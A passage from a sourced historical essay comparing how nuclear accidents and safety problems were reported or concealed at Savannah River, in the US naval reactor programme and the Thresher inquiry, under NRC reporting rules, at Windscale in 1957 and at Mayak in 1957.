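Much of what the public didn't know was unclassified. In the early 1980s Alvarez and a local group, the Energy Research Foundation, requested safety records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified information. After a couple of years they received several thousand pages. In *Deadly Crop in the Tank Farm*, first released in 1986, Makhijani, Alvarez and Blackwelder (2012) used official records that included a database of some 14,000 unusual events at the plant's waste tanks. In November 1986 the Charlotte Observer used the same law to find that plutonium had built up past safety limits four times between 1983 and 1985, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Officials could also keep unclassified documents from the public. When William Lawless, a department engineer, wrote an unclassified report criticising how the plant stored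 waste, his superiors declined to make it "final", so it never became routinely available, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste*.

Alvarez knew what to ask for because retired insiders, including the plant's first head of radiation safety, helped him, and because Du Pont's reporting system had changed little since the early 1950s.

The department later improved its internal reporting without becoming much more open. By March 1990 the energy secretary, James Watkins, was receiving a daily briefing on problems such as contamination and reactor safety at weapons plants around the country. That month staff accidentally faxed one of these briefings to state governors, and three hours later the department sent a second note asking them to disregard and destroy it, according to The New York Times' *Arms Plant Problems Are Disclosed by Mistake* (1990).

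### Rickover's system of reports

By then the Navy had spent decades collecting reports of problems in secret. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led its reactor programme since the late 1940s, explained his methods to a House subcommittee in May 1979, two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, which became public the day it happened. He was then responsible for 153 reactors, most of them in submarines. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979), he stressed having one person answerable for everything, arguing that sharing responsibility "really means that no one is responsible". He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian energy agency, so design, construction, training, operation and repair all came under him.

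That arrangement would be dangerous if the person in charge heard only good news, so Rickover worked to hear about problems too. Ships reported faults in their propulsion plants through a formal system, and each captain also had to write to him periodically about them. At the land-based training reactors, his field staff, certain contractor managers and the senior naval officer all sent him weekly letters about problems they had seen and what was being done about them. His staff inspected crews in the fleet, as did separate examining boards set up by the head of the Navy. Auditors also stayed at the training reactors for long periods to watch the crews at work.

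The overlap between these reports probably mattered more than their number. Several people with different employers wrote to the same man about the same reactor, so a local manager who left out a problem risked having a colleague mention it. At Savannah River, the department depended mostly on Du Pont for information, and the department's own safety staff could miss an important meeting because the local office forgot to invite them.

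Rickover also used what one crew learned to correct the manuals for other reactors, so secrecy didn't prevent his organisation from learning from its mistakes. Two outside bodies, the NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety, reviewed the safety of the ships' operation, though the NRC did not license the ships as it did power stations. The public received a yearly report on the radioactivity the ships discharged.

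The programme is also evidence against the claim that military origins made reactors dangerous. Rickover said that military requirements led him to build more cautiously than civil designers did, because a warship's reactor had to survive battle shock, be repairable at sea, and run close to where the crew slept. He resisted pressure to remove 100 tons of radiation shielding from a typical submarine, which he said would have made the ship only 2 percent lighter but increased the crew's exposure tenfold. Designers of plutonium reactors had no such reason for caution, since nobody had to live beside the reactors for months at a time.

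Most of this evidence comes from Rickover, who was defending his life's work. He told the subcommittee that no naval reactor had ever had an accident. Few outsiders had the access to test that claim. The claim also left out the loss of a nuclear submarine, because the Navy did not attribute the sinking to the reactor.

### The Thresher and its closed records

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy did not hide the loss. It ordered a court of inquiry the same day, and the court reported in June. *Fifty-Seven Years Later* (Eatinger, 2020) reports that the court could not establish the cause but thought flooding in the engine room was the most probable.

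The Navy acted on that finding within months by starting SUBSAFE, a programme under which it must certify the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and let the vessel surface after flooding. Barndollar (2020) writes in *Federal judge orders release of USS Thresher investigative documents* that the disaster changed submarine safety forever. So the engineers and officers who could prevent another sinking quickly got what they needed from the inquiry, while the public saw very little of its record.

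In 1998 the Navy began reviewing the record, with the stated aim of releasing information whenever possible. By February 2012 it had declassified up to three-quarters of the material, but it then decided not to publish it. Anyone who wanted it could request it. James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, did so in April 2019, hoping to have the papers before a memorial was dedicated at Arlington National Cemetery that September. The Navy had not released them by July, when he sued in *Bryant v Dept of Navy* (2019).

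In February 2020 Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the Navy to review 300 pages a month and start releasing them by mid-May. According to The Columbian's *Retired captain brings Navy's worst sub disaster back to the surface*, he told the court that he normally deferred to the government. Bryant told The Day, in *Federal judge rules that Navy must release documents*, that McFadden thought the government was being overly cautious in this case. The disclosure delay was therefore close to zero for the sinking and 57 years for much of the inquiry.

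Classification explains this delay better than it explains Savannah River's. The record described a warship's construction and diving performance, and some of it could have helped an enemy even decades later. But secrecy law can't explain why the Navy held back pages it had already declassified.

The delay mattered to outside engineers as well as to the families. The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher* reports that Bruce Rule, a naval acoustics expert who testified to the inquiry, believes the flooding never happened, because recordings from that day contain no sound of high-pressure water striking the inside of the hull. The safety programme may be worth having even if he is right, since it guards against a real danger. But without the inquiry's record, outside engineers could not judge whether the Navy had missed a second cause that it also needed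 to fix.

### What licensed operators must report

The operator of a civil power station has much less freedom than Du Pont had to decide which problems are worth mentioning. Federal rules list the events it must report by telephone and give it a deadline for each. These are the main ones in the version in force in July 2026, from the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*:

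| Deadline | What the operator must report |
|---|---|
| Immediately after telling state or local authorities, and within one hour | Any declared emergency |
| One hour | A deliberate departure from the plant's operating limits, which the rules allow in an emergency |
| Four hours | A shutdown that those limits require; most activations of the reactor's protection system while it is running; any safety or environmental event for which the operator plans a news release |
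| Eight hours | Serious damage to a main safety barrier; an unanalysed condition that significantly reduces safety; a fault that could have disabled an essential safety system |

The calls go to the NRC's operations centre, usually over a dedicated line. While an event continues, the operator must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Savannah River's operators had such information on 7 August 1988, but neither their own procedures nor the department's rules specified what to do with it. Peach noted that a commercial reactor's operating limits would have required operators to compare the predicted and actual behaviour and take prescribed action if the two differed too much.

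The NRC says it requires immediate reports because it may have to act to protect people and because it needs accurate information when the public is worried. A written report follows the more significant events. The public can read these reports in the NRC's document collection, and the NRC posts the telephone notifications on its website. It also sends operators notices about faults that might affect other plants. An NRC list of these notices from December 1985 includes notices about cracks in the containments of boiling-water reactors and missing parts in a Westinghouse protection system. Ridgely wrote his list in the same year, but nobody outside the weapons complex's officials and advisers saw it until it was leaked.

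The civil rules have become less demanding in some respects. In 1983 the NRC revised them to require early reports only on matters useful to its work (*Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*). The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back the reporting of events with little safety significance. According to a 2003 Federal Register notice, the associated changes extended the deadline for some calls from four hours to eight, and for written reports from 30 days to 60. Even 60 days is short compared with the eight months that passed before the department heard about the cracked pipe.

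The rules also have an obvious weakness because they rely on operators to report their own faults. A company that wanted to hide a fault could stay silent and hope that the NRC's inspectors, who work at each station, didn't notice. The comparison with Savannah River is fair only for the later incidents, because in 1960, 1965 and 1970 the NRC did not exist and the AEC both promoted and licensed civil nuclear power.

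### The missing regulator

An organisation can keep the public uninformed about a hazard while its own staff know a great deal, as the Navy did after the Thresher sank. Its staff can also fail to tell one another, as happened at Savannah River. Classification is an obvious cause of the first problem but a weaker explanation for the second. Secrecy law covered both programmes, yet Rickover knew more about his reactors than the energy secretary knew about Savannah River's.

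The lack of an outside regulator is the main alternative explanation, and people on both sides of the 1988 dispute accepted it. GAO had recommended independent oversight of the department since 1981. Peach told Congress that the contractors appeared to be "really in control", and the energy secretary, John Herrington, admitted that "things got too cozy" between his managers and the plant's operators. Remick, who rejected the talk of a cover-up, blamed the people who had broken up the AEC and its congressional committee, because this removed the weapons reactors from independent regulation. His history is doubtful, since AIP traces the separation of military from civil plants to a decision by Congress in the early 1950s, and several of the worst incidents on Ridgely's list happened while the AEC still existed.

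Secrecy probably contributed to the plants' lack of an outside regulator. Remick listed security restrictions among the reasons the plant had fallen behind the outside world. But secrecy didn't make outside inspection impossible, because the NRC was already reviewing the Navy's secret reactors. The government could have given NRC inspectors the clearances to visit Savannah River too, and for decades it chose not to.

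The Navy is a difficult case for the regulator explanation as well. The NRC advised Rickover but could not take away a licence, so his programme largely regulated itself, and by his account it still dealt with problems quickly. Savannah River's problem may have been the lack of someone, inside or outside the programme, who understood reactors and would personally take the blame for an accident. But a system that relies on such a person may depend on his character. Peach wanted the Energy Department to have accountable managers and a strong internal safety office, and thought it also needed an independent body.

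An outside regulator matters more for what the public learns, provided that the regulator publishes. The NRC's reviews of naval ships did not make the Thresher record public, but its rules for civil stations routinely make operators' problems public. State ownership doesn't prevent this, since the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority reports incidents at its power stations under the same rules as private companies.

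The effect of production pressure is harder to isolate. Herrington conceded that managers had often neglected safety to keep weapons production on schedule, and a regulator without the power to stop a reactor might not have changed that. Stopping the reactors proved expensive. After the three reactors shut down in 1988, the department spent about $1.5 billion repairing the K reactor, then placed it on standby in 1993, according to The Washington Post's *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set* (1993).

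This evidence suggests that the lack of an outside regulator explains more of Savannah River's internal silence than classification does. The plant's military purpose is still an indirect part of the explanation, because its weapons work exempted it from outside regulation. Congress moved to reduce that exemption in 1988 by creating an independent safety board for the weapons plants.

The boundary between the civil and military systems is now moving in the other direction. In 2026 the NRC proposed letting applicants for civil licences rely on reactor designs that the Energy Department or the Department of War had authorised and tested. Applicants would still have to show that the design met the NRC's safety requirements and account for any changes to it. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reports that the NRC has been overhauling its Differing Views Program, through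 which staff can record disagreement. If the NRC adopts the proposal, the safety of some civil reactors will depend partly on how candidly two agencies that authorise their own reactors report what went wrong in the tests.

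## The Windscale fire and its withheld report

Britain's plutonium works had no outside regulator in 1957 either. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, made the country's nuclear weapons, ran the reactors that supplied them, and helped plan the first civil nuclear power stations. *Going Critical*, a hostile history of British nuclear power, describes Parliament's control over the Authority as "limited and tenuous" (Patterson, 1985). When a reactor at the Authority's Windscale works caught fire that October, officials announced the accident within two days, but the government kept the investigators' report secret for thirty years.

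### Two reactors built for the bomb

Windscale stood on the coast of Cumberland, in north-west England. Its two reactors, known as piles, made plutonium for British bombs. Lord Mills, the minister of power, told the House of Lords that engineers had begun designing the piles in 1947 and completed them in 1950 (Hansard, 1957).

A pile was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels that held about 70,000 cartridges of uranium fuel sealed in aluminium alloy. The graphite slowed the neutrons enough to keep a chain reaction going. Fans blew two tons of air a second past the fuel and up a chimney more than 400 feet tall, according to a Nuclear Engineering International retrospective on the accident. Air cooling was simple, but air feeds a fire, and anything that escaped from a broken cartridge went straight up the chimney.

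In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research centre, worked out what would happen if a pile caught fire. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him nobody could filter that much air. Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, later came back from the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top. The staff of Sir Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the bomb factories, called them "Cockcroft's follies".

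The bomb programme also reduced the safety margin in other ways. In 1950, under a pressing timetable, staff at the site trimmed the fins on the fuel cartridges, according to Lowry (2017). The fins carried heat from the fuel into the air, so trimming them presumably left less protection against overheating. By 1957 the core also held cartridges of lithium and magnesium for making tritium. Britain was then developing a hydrogen bomb without American help. Magnesium burns readily, so these cartridges added a second possible source of fire.

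The graphite was the least familiar danger. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the graphite's crystal, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy after the physicist Eugene Wigner. This also distorts the graphite. To release the energy, the operators turned off the cooling air, ran the chain reaction at low power until the graphite was warm, and then stopped the reaction. The displaced atoms slipped back into place, giving off heat that freed others, and the release spread through the pile over several days.

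During a release, the Windscale operators heated the reactor with the cooling turned off, so they needed to know its temperature accurately. They had too few instruments because the designers had built the piles before anyone knew that releases would be necessary. The equipment that detected burst cartridges needed a flow of air, so it did not work during a release. David Mosey, who spent 30 years in the Canadian nuclear industry and wrote a study of reactor accidents, noted that the only formal written guidance was a memo of fewer than 100 words.

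This evidence supports the design claim better than Hanford's iodine does. Hanford could remove most of its iodine by letting fuel cool for longer, but no similar delay could make an air-cooled pile hard to set alight. According to Hansard, Viscount Stonehaven, who defended the Authority in the Lords, called the air cooling a necessary feature at the time, before people knew much about these things.

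### From the second heating to the water hoses

Staff began the eighth Wigner release in Pile No. 1 in the week of 7 October. On the 8th they started the chain reaction a second time, as they had on several earlier occasions, to release the remaining energy. The investigators later concluded that they did this too soon and too quickly, while parts of the pile were still heating up. The extra heat most probably burst one or more uranium cartridges, and the exposed metal oxidised slowly and grew hotter until it burned. The investigators could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, concluded that the exact cause was still unclear and that engineers might learn more when they dismantled the pile.

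The staff did not discover the fire until the afternoon of 10 October. When they tried to use the gear for finding burst cartridges, it jammed. At 6.46 that evening, observers looking through an inspection hole saw a glow on the rear face of the pile. The flames were yellow by 8 p.m. and blue by 8.30.

The general manager, Gethin Davey, was ill with flu, and colleagues persuaded him to go home during the night. His deputy, Tom Tuohy, had been at home nursing his family, who also had flu, when Davey telephoned. Tuohy told his family to keep the windows closed, then went to the top of the pile without his radiation badge so that nobody could order him to stop work. He estimated that fuel was burning in about 120 channels. Workers were trying to push out the hot, distorted cartridges with steel rods.

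The managers were reluctant to use water, and Lowry quotes Tuohy as telling the inquiry that they were "quite honestly frightened" of it. Molten metal can strip the oxygen from water and leave hydrogen, which might have exploded when it mixed with air and blown out the chimney's filters. Replacing air with water could also have restarted the chain reaction. But if the graphite became much hotter than 1,200°C, it might release still more stored energy and set the whole pile alight.

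Around dawn they tried carbon dioxide from the neighbouring Calder Hall reactors, without much effect. At 8.55 a.m. on 11 October they turned on the water, which at first did nothing. Tuohy then switched off the fans, which had kept conditions bearable for the firefighters but had also fed the fire with air, and the fire died down. The crew kept the water running for about thirty hours. The filters had not prevented two large releases of radioactivity, one carried north-east by the wind and the other south-east across England.

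### What the public learned and when

Shortly after midnight, before anyone tried the water, the managers had warned the chief constable of Cumberland of a possible emergency, and he planned for buses to take people away. Factory workers had instructions to stay indoors and wear masks, but nobody warned the neighbours. According to Hansard, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later told Parliament that the radioactivity in the air and on the ground had never approached a level that might endanger the public. A local MP, Frank Anderson, complained that almost 24 hours had passed before people heard anything.

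| Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| 11 October 1957 | Between 2,000 and 3,000 workers arrived home early, the first sign to many local people that something was wrong |
| 12 October | The Times printed an official statement that the pile would probably be out of use for some months |
| 14 October | The Times reported a stop on milk from farms near Windscale |
| 15 October | The Authority announced an inquiry under Sir William Penney, which sat from 17 to 25 October |
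| 21 October | A newsreel told cinema audiences that the milk ban covered 200 square miles |
| 29 October | Macmillan told MPs that he had received Penney's report |
| 8 November | Macmillan made a statement and published a White Paper, a government report to Parliament |
| 23 November | The last milk restrictions ended |
| 3 July 1958 | The government published a further technical study by a committee under the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck |
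| September 1958 | A scientific paper mentioned that the fire had released polonium |
| January 1988 | The Public Record Office opened Penney's full report |

The early newspaper accounts gave little detail, but Digital History Lab, which examined the coverage, found that The Times mentioned on 12 October that Windscale made plutonium for atomic bombs. The report of the milk ban two days later, which Batten (2011) cites in a study of the farmers' compensation, gave families a reason to change what their children drank, whereas Hanford's neighbours had received no such warning.

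Officials first stopped milk from 17 farms, then extended the ban. According to a newsreel script held by Learning on Screen, milk samples contained six times the level of iodine that international health standards allowed. The restrictions lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected area. Farmers and dairies poured some three million litres of milk down drains, and the Authority paid for it.

The polonium release took longer to become public. The piles produced polonium-210 for the triggers of British bombs, so its presence in the smoke revealed something about the weapons as well as the accident. When an MP asked in 1988 for the first official mention of the release, a minister cited two 1958 papers by the Authority's employees, according to Hansard (1988). One appeared in *Nature*, and *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957* (Dunster, Howells and Templeton, 1958)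 was a paper for a United Nations conference in Geneva that September. News of the release therefore took about eleven months to reach specialists who read such papers, and probably much longer to reach the farmers.

### What the White Paper left out

Penney was an awkward choice for an independent judge. According to a catalogue entry in The National Archives' *United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority* records, he directed the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment, which used Windscale's plutonium. Labour MPs asked for an inquiry by somebody further from the bomb programme. Macmillan replied, correctly, that almost all the experts worked for the Authority in one way or another, which was part of the reason an independent inquiry was difficult.

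Penney's committee nevertheless worked quickly. It interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits, and finished its 31-page report on 26 October. Macmillan described the report as written "with scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", but did not publish it. The White Paper instead contained a less technical version by the same committee, with annexes on health, responsibility and the safety of civil power stations.

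Its account of the immediate cause was faithful. Readers in 1957 could learn that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, that the instruments were inadequate, and that the operating staff had made "faults of judgment", which the Authority attributed to weaknesses in its own organisation. They could also learn that the managers, unsure what water would do, had warned the police before using it.

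The public also did not get the technical detail of how the piles worked, Penney's full criticism of the Authority's equipment and management, or his vivid account of the night, with the changing colour of the flames and the fear that the whole pile might ignite. The White Paper also left out the polonium, if the minister was right in 1988 about when officials first mentioned it. The 234-page transcript of the witnesses' evidence stayed classified too, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*.

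These omissions mattered most to the people who had run the pile. Macmillan told the Commons that the fire began during a "routine maintenance operation", though Wigner releases were still new and poorly understood. Because the evidence was secret, people could easily conclude that someone had bungled an ordinary job. According to The Press' *Accident at Windscale* (1957), Stanley Mayne, the leader of the scientists' union, protested in December that the man publicly blamed for the decision had not been there when it was made. Arnold later sided with the staff. In Barnaby's interview with her, *No stranger to fall-out* (1998), she called their official treatment "weasly" and said that a well-known man had pressed her to remove her criticism of it from her book.

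The government also would not let Hinton see the full report, though he was about to take charge of generating electricity for England and Wales, including from nuclear stations. The White Paper assured the public that a fire of this kind could not happen in those stations, which were cooled by carbon dioxide in a closed circuit instead of by air. The claim about the design was reasonable, but the report's criticisms of management could have applied to any reactor.

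In January 1988 people disagreed about how much the newly opened files revealed. *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that officials had covered up the true extent of the accident until then. According to Hansard, the energy minister Michael Spicer said the files held nothing about causes or effects that was not already public. Both claims were overstated. The White Paper had given the main cause, and scientists had published fallout measurements in 1958, but Penney's frank assessment of the Authority was new.

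### Macmillan's promise and his reasons

On 29 October, according to Hansard, Macmillan promised MPs "a full report to this House". On 6 November he told his Cabinet that he would not publish Penney's report. Two days later, according to Hansard, he said he was anxious to give the country "the fullest possible information about the accident".

He explained this decision publicly in his introduction to the White Paper, writing that the report was a technical document about a defence installation and that publishing it would not be in the national interest. He gave the Cabinet the same reasons and one more that he did not give the public. The Cabinet Secretary's notes, now in The National Archives, record him calling publication "specially inopportune now in light of Anglo-U.S. discussions" on atomic energy.

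The timing makes the American motive very plausible. The United States had ended the two countries' wartime atomic partnership in 1946, and successive British prime ministers had tried to restore it. Macmillan met President Eisenhower in Washington from 23 to 25 October, while Penney's committee was taking evidence. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, White House, Washington, October 25, 1957* (1957) shows that Sir Edwin Plowden, the Authority's chairman, was with Macmillan at the White House on the last day. Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to change the law restricting the sharing of nuclear information, and Congress was expected to examine the plan closely, according to a press report of 30 October in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

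Arnold saw Macmillan's copy of the report. His private secretary had attached a note saying it was technical and he would not want to read it, but Macmillan had marked every page in red. Arnold concluded that he feared giving ammunition to Americans who opposed cooperation. In 1988 the Authority's secretary, Mark Baker, also said that the guidance had come from "a high political level" and chiefly concerned American perceptions. By then the Authority had an interest in blaming politicians, but the Cabinet notes of 1957 support his account.

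Files opened in 1988 showed that Britain had given information from the inquiry to a team from the American atomic energy programme, so American officials already knew a good deal. If Macmillan trusted American experts with this information, he was probably worried about Congress and the newspapers. Keeping an embarrassing report from an ally's legislators may have served British defence policy, but that is very different from protecting the design of a weapon. It is also unclear whether publication would have ruined the agreement, which the two governments signed in 1958. Barnaby reports that the Americans agreed to cooperate largely because Britain had succeeded in designing a hydrogen bomb.

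A second motive was to protect the Authority and its civil programme. In March 1957, after the Suez crisis interrupted oil supplies, the government had expanded its plans to 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1965. Macmillan thought Penney's criticisms could badly shake public confidence in nuclear power. On 29 October he also spoke of maintaining the "unique reputation of our scientists".

Accounts differ on what the Authority wanted. Reuters reported that Macmillan ordered a rewrite after members of the Authority expressed concern about the findings. Richard Wakeford, a radiation scientist who knew Arnold and wrote her obituary, *Lorna Arnold* (2014), says that Macmillan withheld the report against the Authority's advice, and Nuclear Engineering International reports the same. The Authority's members may have disliked the report but still wanted it published. If so, the security argument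 looks weak, because the Authority ran the piles and knew better than the prime minister which details were sensitive.

There is less evidence of party politics in 1957. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, pressed for publication but agreed that some things might have to stay secret for security reasons, and peers from several parties praised the White Paper or the staff. Political interest is clearer later. According to Wakeford, Margaret Thatcher, who was prime minister when the files came out, was apparently unhappy with how Arnold had treated the earlier Conservative government. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of 30 year old records about the Windscale fire in 1957* (2016) lists a confidential file that Thatcher's office kept during 1987 on the release of the records.

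Windscale therefore gives the information claim only partial support. Weapons work gave Macmillan a respectable reason and a diplomatic motive to withhold the report, and an ordinary factory fire would have given him neither. Arnold thought fear of spies had made secrecy a habit in the industry. But the weapons connection did not stop officials from announcing the fire or the contaminated milk. The explosion at Mayak had happened only the month before, and the Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989, as IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* notes. This contrast favors regime type as an explanation for hiding an accident, though regime type explains less about hiding its causes.

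The thirty-year delay in releasing Penney's report is a poor measure of nuclear secrecy, because the report came out under the general rule for opening old British government records, which also covered papers with no connection to weapons. In May 1986, just after Chernobyl, a minister who was asked for the full report referred MPs to the published White Papers, according to Hansard (1986). The government does not seem to have explained why information about a pile that had been shut for almost 29 years still needed protecting.

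The fire led to the creation of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which licensed and inspected Britain's nuclear stations and factories. Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the piles on the day of the fire and was deeply affected by it, joined the inspectorate in 1960 and became its chief in 1976.

### Estimates of the health effects

The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels (nearly 49,000 curies) of iodine-131, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024). That is about as much as Hanford emitted in an average month of 1945 and roughly five times the best estimate for the Green Run.

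In 1957 a committee of the Medical Research Council judged it "in the highest degree unlikely" that anyone's health had suffered. Officials had set the limit for the milk ban to keep a child's thyroid dose below 200 milligray, a measure of absorbed radiation. Among 125 people they checked downwind, children typically had doses of a few tens of milligray, and the highest was 160. Some children had evidently drunk contaminated milk despite the ban, and unmeasured children may have received up to 360 milligray.

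Scientists later calculated a small number of cancers from the combined dose to everyone exposed. One tentative estimate was about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, including around eight in Cumbria, the county that now contains Windscale. A later estimate of the risk would raise both figures by a third. Estimates for all cancers are higher. The local newspaper article *Windscale nuclear disaster 60 years on*, in the Times & Star, gives up to 190 cases, 100 of them fatal. Bellona, an environmental group, reports that the first official estimate came only in 1982 and attributed 32 deaths and at least 260 cancers to the fire. It also reports that independent experts believe more than a thousand people died, but gives no calculation to support this. All these figures depend on assumptions about the effects of small doses, and no doctor could identify which people had cancers caused by the fire.

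McNally and colleagues looked for the cancers directly by following 56,086 people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958, who were young children or in the womb at the time of the fire. Among the 4,709 born in the more contaminated areas, there were five cases of thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020. At the rate in the rest of the county, there would have been about seven. The most contaminated area had no cases, but only 643 of the children had been born there.

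These numbers are too small to show that the fire did no harm. The true rate in the two contaminated areas combined could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter to one and a half times the rate elsewhere in Cumbria. Complete national cancer records also began only in 1981, so the study could not count anyone who developed thyroid cancer in the first 23 years after the fire.

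## The Mayak explosion and the silence of two governments

Eleven days before staff at Windscale discovered their fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet Union's first plutonium works, near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. The American government began receiving reports of an accident there in 1958 but said nothing in public for almost twenty years. Mayak did the same work as Hanford, with similar technology and similar secrecy, but under a dictatorship, so comparing the two is a good test of how much regime type matters.

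### A plutonium works on a small river

Mayak began operating in 1948. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, known as Sredmash, later ran it along with the rest of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. Until 1953, workers received an average of around 200 milligray or more of external radiation a year, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, a study of the plant's city. Some people accumulated as much as 10,000 milligray.

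The workers lived five to ten kilometres away in Chelyabinsk-40, now called Ozyorsk, a closed city that outsiders could not enter freely. The historian Kate Brown, in *The Kyshtym Explosion*, describes a pleasant, leafy place where residents had higher wages and better housing, schools and health care than most Soviet citizens. In return, workers had to undergo political vetting and swear to keep the plant secret.

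Soran and Stillman (1982), two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* that Mayak's designers borrowed heavily from Hanford, partly by reading the official account of the bomb project that the United States published in August 1945. Both plants discharged used reactor cooling water into a river. But the Columbia carries an average of 121,000 cubic feet a second past Hanford, and Soran and Stillman estimated the flow of Mayak's river, the Techa, at about a thousandth of that. Hanford relied on the river to dilute the discharge, so the same practice was far more dangerous at Mayak.

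From 1949 to 1956, Mayak also discharged liquid waste containing more than 100 petabecquerels, or about 2.7 million curies, into the Techa, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. It released about 98 percent of this between December 1949 and November 1951. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, count more than 30,000 exposed people who lived in the riverside villages between 1950 and 1961. The plant also used nearby lakes as waste reservoirs. In 1967 one of them, Lake Karachay, partly dried out, and the wind spread its contaminated sediment over 1,800 square kilometres.

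The authorities eventually warned people about the river. In August 1960 an office worker who had gone to help with a harvest saw signs at a bridge over the Techa forbidding anyone to drink the polluted water. His account later reached the CIA and is included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The signs show that even a secretive dictatorship could warn people of a hazard without revealing its source when it wanted to.

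### How the tank exploded

The waste from extracting plutonium is so radioactive that it heats itself. Mayak kept it in stainless-steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres, in concrete-lined trenches just below the ground. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, explain that heat exchangers cooled the tanks but could not be repaired because of their design. In 1956 one of them developed a fault and went out of use. The plant's specialists calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, so nobody tried to restore the cooling for more than a year.

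The calculation was wrong. As the waste heated up, its water evaporated and left a crust of nitrate and acetate salts. When hot, sodium nitrate gives off oxygen, which lets acetate burn very quickly. On 29 September 1957 a spark from a faulty instrument apparently set off the mixture. The explosion was chemical and involved no nuclear chain reaction. Kabakchi and colleagues heated small samples of such salts and found that one with 30 percent acetate reacted intensely at 385°C, while one with 10 percent reacted much more weakly. They calculated that 30 tonnes of the dried salts could have exploded with the force of 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT, enough to burst the tank and throw its contents a kilometre into the air. An earlier estimate was 5 to 10 tonnes of TNT.

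The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Roughly nine-tenths fell near the tank, and the wind carried the other 2 million curies to the north-east. Some of this was strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years, so the land stayed contaminated for decades. The affected area covers 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometres by the broadest measure, which includes very lightly contaminated land.

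The authorities emptied the worst-affected villages within ten days. By then the residents had received an estimated 650 to 1,300 milligray of external radiation, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. A dose of around 1,000 milligray to the whole body within a few days can cause radiation sickness. People 35 to 55 kilometres from the plant waited up to 250 days to leave and received 50 to 270 milligray, while those in less contaminated villages stayed.

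Nobody told the villagers about the explosion. The office worker had heard that the authorities burned contaminated villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. Another informant described panic in Kamensk-Uralsky, a town to the north-east, where all the food shops closed as a precaution. Fresh supplies arrived two days later by train and truck. A few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters that most people could not get. These stories are second-hand, and the CIA later thought little of such reports, but the account of burned villages fits what a Soviet scientist saw in 1960.

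The Soviet government evacuated people despite its secrecy, though the secrecy probably made the evacuation more frightening. Groves had refused even to rehearse an evacuation at Hanford.

### Medvedev and the experts who doubted him

In 1958 and 1959, newspapers in Copenhagen and Austria printed vague reports of a Soviet nuclear accident. Few people outside the intelligence agencies took much notice until November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist living in England, described it in *New Scientist*. He wrote that buried reactor waste had overheated and erupted like a volcano, and that hundreds of people had died.

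American officials at first looked in the wrong place. They thought the burial ground was near Blagoveshchensk, a town on the other side of the Urals, and in December 1976 a CIA photographic analyst reported finding no waste site there.

Medvedev then found evidence in Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had been publishing studies of plants and animals in contaminated areas without saying where the areas were or how they had become contaminated. He worked out the region from the species they named. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, John Trabalka and his colleagues applied the same method to more than 150 papers and concluded in 1979 that a large part of the southern Urals was contaminated. They also found that the fallout contained surprisingly little caesium-137 compared with strontium-90. This suggested that the plant had already chemically removed caesium from the waste,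 which would have left the waste rich in explosive nitrates. They proposed that the cooling in a waste store had failed and the contents had then exploded. Kabakchi and colleagues later judged that the Western reconstructions were essentially correct.

Other American experts thought a waste explosion was impossible. In January 1978 Dale Myers, under secretary of energy, told the chairman of a House committee that the Department of Energy had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" of that kind in its own waste. Soran and Stillman, writing at the department's request, blamed the contamination on Soviet carelessness with cooling water and smoke. They suggested that acid rain from the chemical plant could have killed the vegetation.

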